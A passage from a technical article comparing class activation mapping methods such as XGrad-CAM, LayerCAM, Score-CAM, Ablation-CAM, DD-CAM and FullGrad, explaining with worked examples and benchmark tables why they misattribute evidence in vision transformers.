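They looked for weights that violate the two as little as possible. In a network whose only nonlinearity is ReLU, the logit equals the sum of all the products g·A plus a remainder due to the biases of later layers. If this remainder and the interactions between channels are small, both axioms hold approximately when wₖ·ΣAₖ equals the channel's sum of products. Dividing by the channel total gives

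wₖ = Σᵢ gₖ(i)·Aₖ(i) / Σᵢ Aₖ(i).

Fu and colleagues checked the approximation on 1,000 images in five convolutional networks, including VGG-16 and ResNet-101. The neglected terms were small on average in the last spatial layer but large in early layers. They then measured how far each method's maps on VGG-16 departed from the axioms, where 0 means no error:

| Method | Sensitivity error | Conservation error |
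|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.313 | 0.303 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.085 | 0.051 |
| Grad-CAM++ | far above 1 | far above 1 |

The result for Grad-CAM++ is partly due to the scale of its weights. Grad-CAM++ sums the gradients over the Z positions instead of averaging them as Grad-CAM does, so its weights are roughly Z/2 times as large when the gradients are positive. Normalising the heatmap removes that factor.

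Following the axioms more closely made only a small difference in a masking test. When Fu and colleagues masked the 20% of pixels with the highest values in each map, the class probability fell by an average of 49.1% for XGrad-CAM, 46.9% for Grad-CAM and 49.4% for Grad-CAM++.

For rectified features, the XGrad-CAM weight is a true weighted average of the gradients, so it can't exceed the largest gradient. Signed features again remove this limit. In the example channel, the activations 4, −2, −1 and −0.9 sum to only 0.1, and their products with the gradients sum to 0.41. The XGrad-CAM weight is therefore 4.1, while the mean gradient is 0.125 and the largest is 0.2.

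| Method | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.09 | 0.41 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.125 | −0.1125 | 0.0125 |
| XGrad-CAM | 16.4 | −8.2 | −4.1 | −3.69 | 0.41 |

XGrad-CAM gives the correct total for the channel, but its value at position 1 is more than 20 times the true product, so this channel alone could dominate the heatmap. If the last activation were −1.1 instead of −0.9, the activations would sum to −0.1 and the weight would be −3.9, making position 1 strongly negative and the other three positions positive.

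The code in *xgrad cam*, written for the grad-cam library, adds 0.0000001 to the channel total before dividing. This prevents division by zero for a channel that is zero everywhere but has almost no effect on a total of 0.1 or −0.1.

With a pooled head, the problem hardly arises, because the gradients are equal and the activations cancel out of the weight, as the linear-head calculation showed. XGrad-CAM is therefore safe on Swin's final LayerNorm but risky on a ViT with a class-token head. LayerNorm doesn't help there because it centres each token across its channels, which doesn't control a channel's total across the patches. The only CAM methods Nishankar and colleagues tested were Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, so their benchmark can't confirm this prediction.

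### LayerCAM and the sign of the gradient

LayerCAM neither averages gradients nor divides by anything, so it has no denominator that can approach zero. Because gradients in early layers can vary greatly from place to place, it gives each position its own weight, the positive part of the gradient there:

L(i) = ReLU( Σₖ ReLU(gₖ(i)) · Aₖ(i) ).

The only difference from HiResCAM, apart from the final ReLU, is the ReLU on the gradient. Four sign combinations show what it does:

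| A | g | Product g·A | LayerCAM's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| −3 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| −3 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

In a convolutional network with rectified features, only the two rows with A = 3 can occur, so LayerCAM keeps evidence for the class and drops evidence against it. In a transformer, it also drops the 1.5 from A = −3 and g = −0.5, which supports the class just as much as the 1.5 it keeps, and it keeps the −1.5 from A = −3 and g = 0.5. The map therefore shows neither the supporting evidence alone nor the balance of evidence for and against the class.

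The result even depends on an arbitrary choice of sign. Reversing the signs of LayerNorm's gain and bias for one channel, along with the signs of the weights that take that channel as input, reverses the signs of A and g in that channel without changing the function the network computes. This changes LayerCAM's value for the last row of the table from 0 to 1.5. Fu and colleagues list *implementation invariance* among the desirable properties of explanations, meaning that two networks with identical outputs should receive identical explanations. LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ violate it here because both apply a ReLU to the gradient. HiResCAM, Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM give the same explanation for both networks because the two changes of sign cancel. The same change to a rectified convolutional channel would alter the network, because ReLU treats positive and negative values differently.

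Early layers are also less useful in a ViT than in a CNN. ResNet-50's grid shrinks from 56×56 after its first group of blocks to 7×7 after its last, so an earlier map can show finer detail. ViT-B/16 has a 14×14 grid of 16×16-pixel patches in every block, so an earlier map is no finer. Using an earlier layer can still improve coverage, but more nonlinear steps follow it, and computing a separate gradient for each position doesn't make those steps linear. Swin has finer grids in its earlier stages, so LayerCAM could gain resolution there, but the same problem with signs would apply.

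### How LayerNorm can cancel the products

HiResCAM avoids both the unstable division and the premature ReLU, but it can fail if the tapped layer comes just before a LayerNorm. Multiplying a token by a positive constant doesn't change its normalised values, as the tokens (1, 3, 5, 7) and (10, 30, 50, 70) showed earlier. So if a token can affect the logit only through a LayerNorm, increasing all its channels by 1% leaves the logit unchanged. A change this small should move the logit by about 1% of Σₖ gₖ·Aₖ, which is HiResCAM's value for that token, so that value must be zero.

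A token with three channels holding 1, 3 and 5 illustrates this. LayerNorm, without its gain and bias, turns them into about −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If the logit is the third normalised value, the gradients for the original channels are about 0.10, −0.20 and 0.10. Multiplying each channel by its gradient gives about 0.10, −0.61 and 0.51, which add up to zero even though the logit is 1.22. If the user uses the output of LayerNorm instead, the products are 0, 0 and 1.22, and HiResCAM recovers the whole logit.

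This cancellation happens at the point that the pytorch-gradcam tutorial uses for ViT, the output of the second-to-last block. In ViT-B/16 with a class-token head, patch tokens from that point can affect the logit only through the first LayerNorm of block 12. So HiResCAM's map there is blank, apart from rounding errors and the effect of a tiny constant added inside LayerNorm. Stretching the map to the full colour range would make these small values look like evidence. The same cancellation occurs in Swin between the last block and the final LayerNorm. In earlier blocks, the cancellation may be incomplete because the residual connection also carries the token forward without normalisation.

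The other methods can still produce a visible map at such a tap, but they don't recover the lost contribution. XGrad-CAM's values sum to zero before the final ReLU, because the products do, so the map violates conservation completely. In the example, LayerCAM drops the −0.61 and leaves the 0.61 that it would have cancelled. Grad-CAM multiplies each token by the gradients averaged over all patches. The token's own gradients contribute nothing to the result, so all of a patch's heat comes from gradients measured at other patches.

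## Weighting by masking and removal: Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM

Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM weight channels by changing the image or the feature map and running the network again, so saturated or noisy gradients can't distort the weights. Both methods still depend on the presence assumption, so negative values in a transformer are a problem for them too.

### Score-CAM

Wang and colleagues objected that gradients are often noisy and vanish where a function is flat, as a ReLU is for negative inputs. They also showed a case where Grad-CAM ranked channels wrongly. It gave three channels weights of 0.035, 0.027 and 0.021, but when the researchers kept only the part of the image that each channel highlighted, the channel with the largest weight raised the class score least.

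Score-CAM turns this check into the weighting method:

1. Run the network on the image and store the feature map.
2. Enlarge each channel to the size of the image and rescale it to the range from 0 to 1, using m = (A − min A)/(max A − min A).
3. Multiply the image by this mask. The pixel values are already normalised, so a mask value of 0 gives the average colour, not black.
4. Run the network on each masked image and record the class's logit Sₖ, minus the logit for an all-zero image.
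5. Apply softmax across the channels, αₖ = exp(Sₖ)/Σⱼ exp(Sⱼ).
6. Add up the channels with these weights and apply ReLU.

The subtraction in step 4 has no effect, because softmax gives the same result when every score falls by the same amount. If two masked images have logits of 10 and 7, softmax gives the first channel e³ ≈ 20 times the weight of the second. Wang and colleagues found that, in a picture of a boxer dog and a tiger cat, the map for "cat" covered both animals without the softmax and only the cat with it.

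Softmax also makes every weight positive, so a channel that counts against the class gets a small weight instead of a negative one. If the feature maps are rectified, no channel can lower the heatmap's value anywhere, and the final ReLU changes nothing.

In the original tests, which used VGG-16, Wang and colleagues kept the half of the pixels that each map ranked highest in 2,000 ImageNet images and measured the *average drop*, the average percentage fall in the class probability. It was 31.5% for Score-CAM, 47.8% for Grad-CAM and 45.5% for Grad-CAM++. Score-CAM also placed 63.7% of its heat inside the object's box, against 48.1% for Grad-CAM. However, a low average drop is easy to achieve. In *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (2021), a deliberately uninformative map had an average drop of 0.38% on ResNet-50, against 8.61% for Score-CAM.

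Another method in the comparison, RISE, had an average drop of 47.0%. *Explaining Through Transformer Input Sampling* (2023) describes RISE as enlarging small random masks to image size and summing them, weighted by their effect on the prediction. RISE therefore shows how well masking works without masks from the network's channels. On VGG-16, masks made from the channels performed much better than random ones.

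### Ablation-CAM

Desai and Ramaswamy responded to the same criticism of gradients by removing channels:

1. Run the network on the image and store the feature map and the class's logit S.
2. Set one channel to zero at every position, run the remaining layers, and record the new logit Sₖ.
3. Give the channel the weight (S − Sₖ)/S.
4. Repeat for every channel, add up the weighted channels, and apply ReLU.

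Dividing by S scales all the weights equally, so after normalisation only the sign of S matters. S is usually positive for the predicted class, but it may be negative for another class that a user asks about. If that class has a logit of −2 and removing a channel lowers it to −3, the channel supports the class, but its weight is (−2 + 3)/(−2) = −0.5.

On ResNet-50, Desai and Ramaswamy found that Ablation-CAM and Grad-CAM performed almost the same, which they expected because the network has no stack of fully connected layers after the feature map. The two methods' maps still differ, as in the linear-head example.

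### The cost in forward passes

Both methods need one forward pass per channel, plus the original pass. This comes to 769 passes for ViT-B/16 and 2,049 for ResNet-50's last feature map, whereas Grad-CAM needs one forward and one backward pass. Eshghi and colleagues list heavy computation and sensitivity to mask design as recurring weaknesses of gradient-free CAM methods.

Score-CAM has to run the whole network for every mask because each mask changes the input image. Desai and Ramaswamy's Ablation-CAM only needs to rerun the layers after the tap, but the pytorch-grad-cam implementation also reruns the earlier layers for every channel, even though it stores the tapped layer's output. With a tap in block 12 of ViT-B/16, it recomputes the first eleven blocks 768 times on an unchanged image. An experimental option skips some channels, but the default removes each one in turn.

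*DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) timed Grad-CAM, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM on ViT-B/16 and the larger ViT-L/16, which has 1,024 channels. On average, Score-CAM took about 98 times as long as Grad-CAM, and Ablation-CAM took about 167 times as long.

### Masks from channels with negative values

Score-CAM's rescaling always hides the position with the lowest value. In a rectified channel, the pattern is normally absent at that position, but in a transformer it may be where the channel responds most strongly. For example, a channel with values −4, 0, 1 and 1 gives the mask 0, 0.8, 1 and 1, which completely hides the position with the strongest response and leaves the rest of the image nearly untouched.

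Reversing the channel's sign gives 4, 0, −1 and −1, and the mask becomes 1, 0.2, 0 and 0, which is one minus the first mask. Reversing the sign of any channel changes its mask in the same way. As with LayerCAM, a sign change that doesn't affect the network's function still changes the explanation.

Reversing the channel's sign can change the heatmap a lot. Suppose the dog is at the first position, and the "dog" logit is 2 when the mask hides the dog and 8 when the mask shows only the dog. Reversing the sign then multiplies the channel's weight relative to every other channel by e⁶ ≈ 400 and changes the channel's value at the dog from −4 to 4. Because all the weights are positive, the original channel reduces the heat on the dog, while the reversed one adds a lot.

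Score-CAM can also produce a heatmap from values that the classifier never uses, so a visible map is not evidence that those values contributed to the prediction. In a ViT with a class-token head, the final patch tokens have no effect on the logit, and Ablation-CAM gives all their channels a weight of zero. Score-CAM uses the same channels only to mask the image. Because the masked image then passes through the whole network, the weights are non-zero and the map looks like any other.

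### What setting a channel to zero removes

Ablation-CAM can give wrong results even on Swin's final LayerNorm, where the path to the logit is exactly linear. For example, on a four-position grid, a channel with values −3, −3, −3 and 0 has a mean of −2.25. If its classifier weight is 2, it adds −4.5 to the logit. If the other channels add 10.5, the logit is 6.

Setting the channel to zero raises the logit to 10.5, which gives a weight of (6 − 10.5)/6 = −0.75. The channel's part of the heatmap is then 2.25, 2.25, 2.25 and 0, whereas in the original CAM it is −6, −6, −6 and 0. Ablation-CAM therefore marks the three positions that lowered the class's logit as evidence for the class.

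The cause is that the change in the logit already reflects the size and sign of the channel's values, and the method then multiplies by those values again. For a pooled linear head, the channel's total heat is proportional to wₖ·mean(Aₖ)²/S. If S is positive, this total has the sign of wₖ, whether the channel raised or lowered the logit. Rectified channels never have a negative mean, so the double counting affects only the brightness of the map. In a transformer, the mean can be negative, so the heat can have the opposite sign to the channel's effect on the logit, and the result again depends on the arbitrary sign of the channel.

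Zero may also be the wrong value for "absent". If the channel in the example normally holds −3 on plain background and 0 on fur, setting the whole channel to zero keeps the value for fur where it was and adds it at the other three positions.

*DecomCAM* (2024) attributes an outlying Ablation-CAM result on the ResNet-50 version of CLIP to zeroing, and suggests that the technique may not suit large pretrained models. That network is convolutional, so the problem may not be limited to transformers.

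### Removal before LayerNorm and very large channels

When activations are taken before a LayerNorm, removing one channel changes the normalized values of all the others. Take a token with values 9, 1, −1 and −1. Without gain and bias, LayerNorm turns them into about 1.70, −0.24, −0.73 and −0.73. If the first value is set to zero, the outputs are about 0.30, 1.51, −0.90 and −0.90. The second output changes sign and grows sixfold in magnitude, although its input is still 1, and the first output is not zero even though its input is. Ablation-CAM assigns the combined effect of all four changes to the first channel.

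With 768 channels, removing one hardly changes the token's mean and standard deviation unless that channel has a very large value. If one channel holds 100 and the other 767 have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, the token's standard deviation is about 3.7. Setting the large channel to zero reduces this to about 1, so every other normalised value becomes about 3.7 times as large. The channel may get a large weight because removing it rescales the other values, even if it contains no information about the class.

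Such a channel can also dominate the heatmap after LayerNorm. In this example, its normalised value is about 27, while the other channels are typically around 0.3, before the learned gain rescales them all. Score-CAM removes these differences when it makes the masks, but not when it adds up the channels. With equal weights, the large channel would contribute about 100 times as much as a typical one.

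Large values at a single position cause a different problem for Score-CAM. If a channel holds 20 at an outlier token in the background, 2 on the dog and 0 elsewhere, the mask values are 1, 0.1 and 0 respectively. The mask shows a patch of background and hides most of the dog.

The earlier findings about such channels and tokens in DINOv2 and other models don't show how much they change a Score-CAM or Ablation-CAM map.

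### Removal inside the last block

Taking activations from the first LayerNorm of block 12, the layer pytorch-grad-cam's *Introduction* lists for ViT, avoids the rescaling at that LayerNorm. Removing a channel there changes the queries, keys and values of the last attention layer, so it can change both what the class token receives from each patch and how it divides its attention among the patches. It can't change the information already in the class token when it enters the block, so the weights reflect only the last update to that token.

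The result also depends on whether the program removes the channel from the class token as well as from the patches. In the toy block from the discussion of layers, the class token held 1 and the patches 2 and 4, with attention weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the logit was 6. If removal doesn't affect the attention weights, setting the attention layer's input to zero for all three tokens lowers the logit to 2, which gives an Ablation-CAM weight of 0.67. Setting it to zero for only the patches lowers the logit to 3, which gives a weight of 0.5. A quarter of the drop in the first case comes from the class token, but the heatmap distributes all of it over the patches.

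A copy of the library's code, *ablation layer*, removes the channel from every token, including the class token. It also departs from the published method when a feature map contains negative values. It sets a channel to zero only if the smallest value in the array is exactly zero. Otherwise, it replaces the channel with the smallest value minus 10,000,000. A comment in the code notes the change.

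In block 12 of ViT-B/16, this replacement makes the result almost independent of the image. Every token's value vector contains the same very large term, which depends only on the removed channel and the layer's learned weights. Attention averages the value vectors, so the term reaches the class token however attention is divided. The term is much larger than everything the class token accumulated in the first eleven blocks. The final LayerNorm removes the term's size and keeps its direction, which is the same for every image.

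The new logit Sₖ is therefore almost constant for each channel and class. The weight is 1 − Sₖ/S, so for a given class the channels rank in nearly the same order in every image with a positive logit. This follows from the block's equations, and a user could check it by comparing the weights for two unrelated photographs.

The same code has another fault on Swin's final LayerNorm. It processes channels in batches of 32 by default and recalculates the smallest value after each replacement, so it lowers the first channel in a batch by 10 million, the second by 20 million and the last by 320 million. The head is linear, so the weights grow in the same proportion. Two channels with equal classifier weights can differ 32-fold in the heatmap because of their order in the array.

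### Tests on vision transformers

Khadka and colleagues compared CAM methods on 2,000 ImageNet images. The first two columns below show averages over three convolutional networks, and the last column shows averages over ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16. A lower average drop is better.

| Method | Pooled linear head | VGG networks | Vision transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 15.3% | 19.1% | 78.5% |
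| Grad-CAM++ | 19.7% | 20.8% | 85.6% |
| XGrad-CAM | 15.4% | 19.3% | 86.1% |
| Score-CAM | 16.5% | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Ablation-CAM | 19.2% | 24.1% | 56.2% |
| DD-CAM | 13.9% | 16.1% | 8.3% |

Score-CAM may appear to carry over to transformers without loss, while the gradient methods fail, partly because its maps on the transformers contained more heat than Grad-CAM's, which leaves more of the image visible. When Khadka and colleagues instead hid the regions that Score-CAM marked, confidence fell by 20% on the transformers, compared with 36% and 52% on the two groups of convolutional networks.

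Ablation-CAM's 56.2% is hard to interpret because the baselines were based on pytorch-grad-cam, and that library's replacement value of minus 10 million may account for part of the result. A version that sets channels to zero could perform better or worse.

In *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, Sahar, Madni and colleagues (2026) found no such advantage for Score-CAM. They tested 500 ImageNet images on ViT-B/16 and DINOv2, and 500 flower photographs on ViT-B/16. Each cell gives the insertion score, the deletion score and the average drop. *Insertion* adds pixels to an empty image, hottest first, and measures the average class probability along the way, so a higher score is better. *Deletion* removes pixels in the same order, so a lower score is better.

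| Method | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | DINOv2, ImageNet | ViT-B/16, flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.628 / 0.585 / 30.7% | 0.786 / 0.533 / 13.2% | 0.549 / 0.468 / 31.2% |
| Score-CAM | 0.642 / 0.580 / 29.1% | 0.736 / 0.357 / 20.2% | 0.653 / 0.551 / 19.9% |
| ViT-CX | 0.619 / 0.544 / 31.8% | 0.775 / 0.451 / 16.3% | 0.758 / 0.441 / 18.7% |
| RISE | 0.734 / 0.484 / 20.2% | 0.758 / 0.315 / 17.7% | 0.774 / 0.364 / 17.7% |

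RISE beat Score-CAM in all nine comparisons, though the difference in insertion on DINOv2 is small relative to the standard errors. On VGG-16, Score-CAM had beaten RISE easily. One would expect this reversal if a transformer's channels make poor masks, but it isn't conclusive evidence that they do, because RISE also adds up the masks themselves, while Score-CAM adds up the original channels, including their negative values.

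ViT-CX (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022), which was designed for transformers, uses the patch tokens to perturb the image and measures their causal effect on the output. It did much better than Score-CAM on the flowers but not consistently on ImageNet, so being designed for a ViT wasn't enough to beat random masks.

The two studies' results differ most for Grad-CAM, with average drops of 78.5% and 30.7%. The choice of layer may explain this. Sahar and colleagues say they took the patch tokens from the output of the last block. Grad-CAM would be blank there with an ordinary class-token head, which doesn't fit their scores, so they must have used a different head or taken the tokens from a different point. Khadka and colleagues name both the input to the last block and its first LayerNorm as the source of their patch tokens. The size of Score-CAM's advantage over Grad-CAM on a ViT will remain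 unknown until someone compares the methods at one clearly specified layer.

Score-CAM also did worse than iGOS++, a method that needs more computation, on both convolutional networks and transformers. *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (2022) reports average insertion scores of about 0.63 to 0.78 for Score-CAM and 0.90 to 0.97 for iGOS++ on models including ResNet-50, Swin-T and DeiT-S. However, iGOS++ has an advantage on this test because it optimises its mask for insertion and deletion.

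### DD-CAM and the smallest sufficient set

DD-CAM looks for a small set of units that is enough to keep the predicted class, rather than scoring every channel. The units are channels in a convolutional network. In a ViT they are patch tokens, so the method doesn't have to interpret negative channel values.

Khadka and colleagues adapted the search from delta debugging, a technique for finding the part of an input that makes a program fail. Suppose an image has four patches, and the model needs patches 2 and 3 together to predict "dog":

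1. Set patches 1 and 2 to zero. The prediction changes, so restore them. The same happens with patches 3 and 4.
2. Try smaller groups. Setting patch 1 to zero leaves the prediction unchanged, so discard it.
3. Split the remaining patches into {2, 3} and {4}. Removing the first group changes the prediction, but removing patch 4 doesn't, so discard patch 4.
4. Removing either patch 2 or patch 3 now changes the prediction, so stop.

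The result is *1-minimal*, meaning that removing any single unit changes the prediction. The method then weights each remaining unit by how far the logit falls without it, and scales the weights to sum to one.

A 1-minimal set needn't be the smallest or the only one. If a photograph contains two dogs and either would be enough for the prediction, the search can discard one of them completely, and the heatmap then shows sufficient evidence but omits some that the model used.

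For networks with a pooled linear head, Khadka and colleagues test each channel only once and state that the result is still 1-minimal. This claim can be false when some channels favour another class. Suppose three channels add 3, 3 and −4 to the lead of "dog" over "cat", for a total of 2. Removing either of the first two makes the lead −1, so the search keeps both. It then removes the third, and the lead rises to 6. Either of the first two could now be removed without changing the prediction, but the search does not test them again.

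DD-CAM had the lowest average drop on the transformers, 8.3%, and hiding the regions it marked reduced confidence by 40%, twice as much as for Score-CAM. Score-CAM had a slightly higher combined score, 0.810 to 0.799, although DD-CAM had better averages on all three components. On 1,000 chest X-rays, with a convolutional network instead of a transformer, DD-CAM's overlap with radiologists' boxes was 0.263, compared with 0.055 for Score-CAM and 0.059 for Ablation-CAM.

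In a ViT, a patch token set to zero still takes part in the softmax, because LayerNorm turns the zero vector into its learned bias, from which the block computes a key and a value. This contradicts Khadka and colleagues' statement that zeroing leaves the last attention layer operating only on the selected patches. Suppose the class token's query has a scaled dot product of 3 with the key of one selected patch, and 0 with the keys of the 195 zeroed patches and the class token itself. The selected patch then gets only 9% of the attention. Deleting the zeroed patches from the sequence would raise that to 95%. A patch may therefore stay in the "minimal" set because it counteracts the zeroed tokens, not because it contains evidence for the class.

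DD-CAM also leaves the class token untouched. If that token already contains enough information to predict "dog" when it enters the last block, the search may be able to discard every patch, including those that supplied the information.

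## FullGrad and the attempt to account for the whole output

A method that uses a single layer misses any information that bypasses that layer, such as what a ViT's class token already holds when it enters the last block. Srinivas and Fleuret designed FullGrad to account for the whole logit by splitting it into terms from every layer. In a network of ReLUs and linear steps, these terms add up to exactly the logit. A transformer also multiplies and divides activations by one another, so the terms no longer add up to the logit. These operations also distort the gradients that Grad-CAM and its variants rely on.

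### The sum for a ReLU network

Take a ReLU network without biases. Doubling its input doubles every value inside it, because a ReLU either passes a value on or replaces it with zero. Increasing the input by 1% therefore increases the output by 1%. The gradient must predict the same change, which is 1% of each input value multiplied by its gradient, added up over all inputs. The two agree only if

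f(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ.

Biases spoil this argument, since they stay the same when the input doubles. Srinivas and Fleuret solve the problem by treating each bias as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1. Scaling the extra inputs along with the image scales the output again, so

f(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σⱼ bⱼ · ∂f/∂bⱼ.

For example, f(x) = 3·ReLU(2x − 1) + 4 equals 13 at x = 2. The gradient with respect to x is 6, so the input contributes 6 × 2 = 12. The bias of −1 has a gradient of 3 and contributes −3, and the bias of 4 contributes 4. The total is 12 − 3 + 4 = 13.

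This property is called *completeness*. It requires the network to be linear, apart from constants, in a small region around the input. It doesn't require a bottleneck, because evidence that bypasses one layer still appears in the terms for other layers. The biases must include constants that aren't usually considered biases, such as the running averages that batch normalisation subtracts. Srinivas and Fleuret found that these are often much larger than the ordinary bias parameters.

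Srinivas and Fleuret also proved that a map with one value per input can't both satisfy completeness and stay the same wherever the network follows the same linear formula. A linear formula for D inputs has D weights and a constant, which is one number more than the map can hold. *Integrated gradients*, which averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline such as a black image, is complete but lacks the second property. In their example, a function equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both inputs are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. At (4, 4), integrated gradients credits the inputs with 10 and 6. At (1.5, 1.5), it credits them with 2.5 and 3.5, which reverses their order although the formula is still 3x₁ + x₂.

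Completeness guarantees that FullGrad's terms add up to the output, but not that every input affecting the output receives credit. In the earlier example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the gradient at x = 2 is zero, so FullGrad credits the whole output to the constant 1 at the front and nothing to x, even though the output depends on x.

### From exact terms to a heatmap

A convolutional layer uses one bias per channel and adds it at every position. The gradient differs from position to position, so multiplying the two gives a small map for each channel. FullGrad processes these maps as follows:

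1. Take the absolute value at each position.
2. Rescale each channel's map to the range from 0 to 1.
3. Enlarge it to the size of the image.
4. Add up the maps of all channels in all layers, along with a map of the input times its gradient.

Without the first two steps, taking absolute values and dividing each channel by its maximum, the values in the final map would still add up to the logit, apart from the terms of fully connected layers, which have no position. With them, the sum no longer corresponds to the logit. Suppose one channel contributes 6 and −2 at two positions, and another contributes 0.01 and 0.03. The totals are 6.01 and −1.97, so the second position counts against the class. After the two steps, the first channel holds 1 and 0.33 and the second holds 0.33 and 1, so both positions total 1.33. The nearly inactive channel now affects the map as much as the important one, and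 evidence against the class appears as evidence for it.

Srinivas and Fleuret acknowledge this loss, but they kept the two steps because they made the maps sharper and improved their scores. On VGG-16 with batch normalisation, they blacked out each image's lowest-ranked pixels, and the output changed less with FullGrad's ranking than with rankings from Grad-CAM, integrated gradients or two other gradient methods. They started with the lowest-ranked pixels because scattered black pixels disrupt a network's output wherever they are, so removing the highest-ranked ones hardly separated several methods from random removal.

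Another test deleted the highest-ranked pixels from the small photographs in CIFAR-100 and retrained a classifier on what was left. Accuracy fell most when FullGrad ranked the pixels, which suggests that it had found useful ones, though a retrained network may use different evidence from the original.

Taking absolute values made FullGrad perform worse when the sign mattered. When Srinivas and Fleuret tried to turn a handwritten 8 into a 3 by erasing the pixels that favoured 8 over 3, a version of FullGrad that kept the signs did better, but it did worse on the two main tests. They advise choosing the processing to suit the application and its evaluation, so the exact sum behind FullGrad doesn't fully define its map.

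### Which terms a ViT can place on the image

Idiap, the research institute where Srinivas and Fleuret worked, states in its code documentation that the decomposition applies to any ReLU network, but the FullGrad heatmap is specific to convolutional networks. A program written for those networks may collect biases only from convolutional and batch-normalisation layers. ViT-B/16 has no batch normalisation, and in the usual software its only convolution is the step that turns patches into tokens, which has 768 biases. The program would skip about 102,000 biases in the LayerNorms and linear layers of the blocks and in the final LayerNorm. The map would consist of the input-times-gradient term and less than 1% of the biases. A user can check for this by printing the list of included layers before running FullGrad on a transformer.

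Adding the missing layers only partly solves the problem. A linear layer in a ViT applies the same bias to every token. The bias terms for patch tokens can be placed on the patch grid, but each layer also has a term for the class token, which doesn't correspond to any patch. After the attention step in block 12, only the class token can affect the logit, so all later bias terms belong to it and can't be placed on the heatmap.

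### How multiplication and division break the sum

Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (*LibraGrad*, 2024; CVPR 2025) traced FullGrad's failure on transformers to individual operations. They call an operation *FullGrad-complete* if its inputs and biases, each multiplied by its gradient, add up to its output. Linear layers and ReLUs have this property, and so do sums and chains of operations that have it. Residual connections therefore preserve it.

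When a function multiplies two inputs, the products of each input and its gradient do not generally sum to the output. At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, the output is 6 and the gradients are 3 and 2, so the sum is 2·3 + 3·2 = 12, twice the output. The sum is also wrong for division, x₁/x₂. At x₁ = 6 and x₂ = 2, the output is 3, but the terms are 3 and −3, which sum to 0.

LayerNorm divides by a standard deviation, so doubling its input doesn't change its output. Without gain and bias, for example, it turns both (3, 1) and (6, 2) into (1, −1). The products of input and gradient therefore sum to zero here as well, which is why HiResCAM's map can be blank just before a LayerNorm.

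GELU multiplies x by a gate, Φ(x), that also depends on x. At x = 1, the output is 0.84 but input times gradient is 1.08. At x = −1, the output is −0.16 but input times gradient is 0.08, which has the wrong sign.

In attention, the tokens determine both the values and the weights for averaging them. Suppose two patches have values of 4 and 0, and their scaled dot products with the query are 1 and 0. The weights are 0.73 and 0.27, so the output is 2.92. Making all the tokens 1% larger raises the values by 1% and the dot products by about 2%, which shifts weight to the first patch. Input times gradient includes both effects and gives 4.50. If the values are 0 and 4 instead, the output is 1.08 and input times gradient is −0.50.

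These errors don't average out. Mehri and colleagues measured the gap between the predicted class's logit and the sum of FullGrad's terms on 100 ImageNet images. Across seven transformers, six of them large, the average gap was 11.0. Integrated gradients, which is complete in theory, had an average gap of 6.2 when they approximated its integral with 50 steps. For a LayerNorm on its own, the approximation fails because every point on the path from zero to a token is a smaller copy of the token and gives the same output. The output changes only very close to zero, where evenly spaced steps miss it.

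### Implicit biases restore the total but not the location

Srinivas and Fleuret had already proposed a way to handle smooth activations. Near its current input, any smooth function is approximately its slope times the input plus a constant. They call this constant an *implicit bias* and add it to the list of biases. For GELU at x = 1, the output is 0.84 and the slope times the input is 1.08, so the implicit bias is 0.84 − 1.08 = −0.24. Anything the gradient terms do not account for is treated as an implicit bias, so the terms add up to the network's output by definition.

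For LayerNorm, though, the implicit bias is the entire normalised output, because the gradient terms sum to zero. A ViT's logit depends on the image only through the final LayerNorm, so the terms from before that layer, including the input term, also sum to zero. The part of the logit that varies between images is therefore in the final LayerNorm's implicit bias. In ViT-B/16, that bias belongs to the class token, so it has no position on the map.

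Swin also ends in a LayerNorm but pools the whole grid afterwards. Its final implicit bias has a value at every position and, combined with the LayerNorm's learned bias, gives the original CAM map, up to scale and the classifier's constant. The full decomposition therefore amounts to CAM plus terms from earlier layers, which sum to zero but can still change the heatmap.

### LibraGrad changes the backward pass

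LibraGrad leaves the network's predictions alone and changes only how the program computes gradients. Wherever a transformer multiplies an activation by a factor that depends on the input, the program treats the factor as a constant:

- In attention, it holds the softmax weights fixed, so gradients flow only through the values.
- In GELU, it holds the gate Φ(x) fixed.
- In LayerNorm, it holds the standard deviation fixed but still takes the gradient of the subtracted mean.
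- In MLPs that multiply two branches together, a design called SwiGLU, it halves the gradient of each branch.

With this change, every step is linear for the given image, so the terms add up to the logit. GELU at x = 1 now has a gradient of 0.84, so input times gradient equals the output. The attention example gives 0.73·4 = 2.92, and LayerNorm on (3, 1) gives 1 and −1. On all seven transformers, the gap between FullGrad's sum and the logit fell to 0.0. The change takes a few lines of code and adds no computation.

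However, the corrected gradient is no longer the rate at which the logit changes. LibraGrad counts only the values that the class token receives from a patch, so it omits the effect of the patch's key on how much attention the class token gives it.

In attention, Mehri and colleagues assign the whole gradient to the values for mathematical convenience, because the softmax isn't FullGrad-complete. Completeness doesn't show that this choice is right, since they also prove that a product remains complete under any split of the gradient between its two factors, provided the shares add up to one. For example, a product of 6 could be attributed entirely to either factor or split 3 and 3. Whether assigning everything to the values reveals more about the network is an empirical question.

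### What the plus sign means

Most of the CAM methods that Mehri and colleagues tested have a plus sign in their names. GradCAM+ and XGradCAM+ sum maps from successive layers, whereas GradCAM and XGradCAM use only one layer. FullGrad+ keeps all the bias terms and adds to them every layer's activations multiplied by their gradients.

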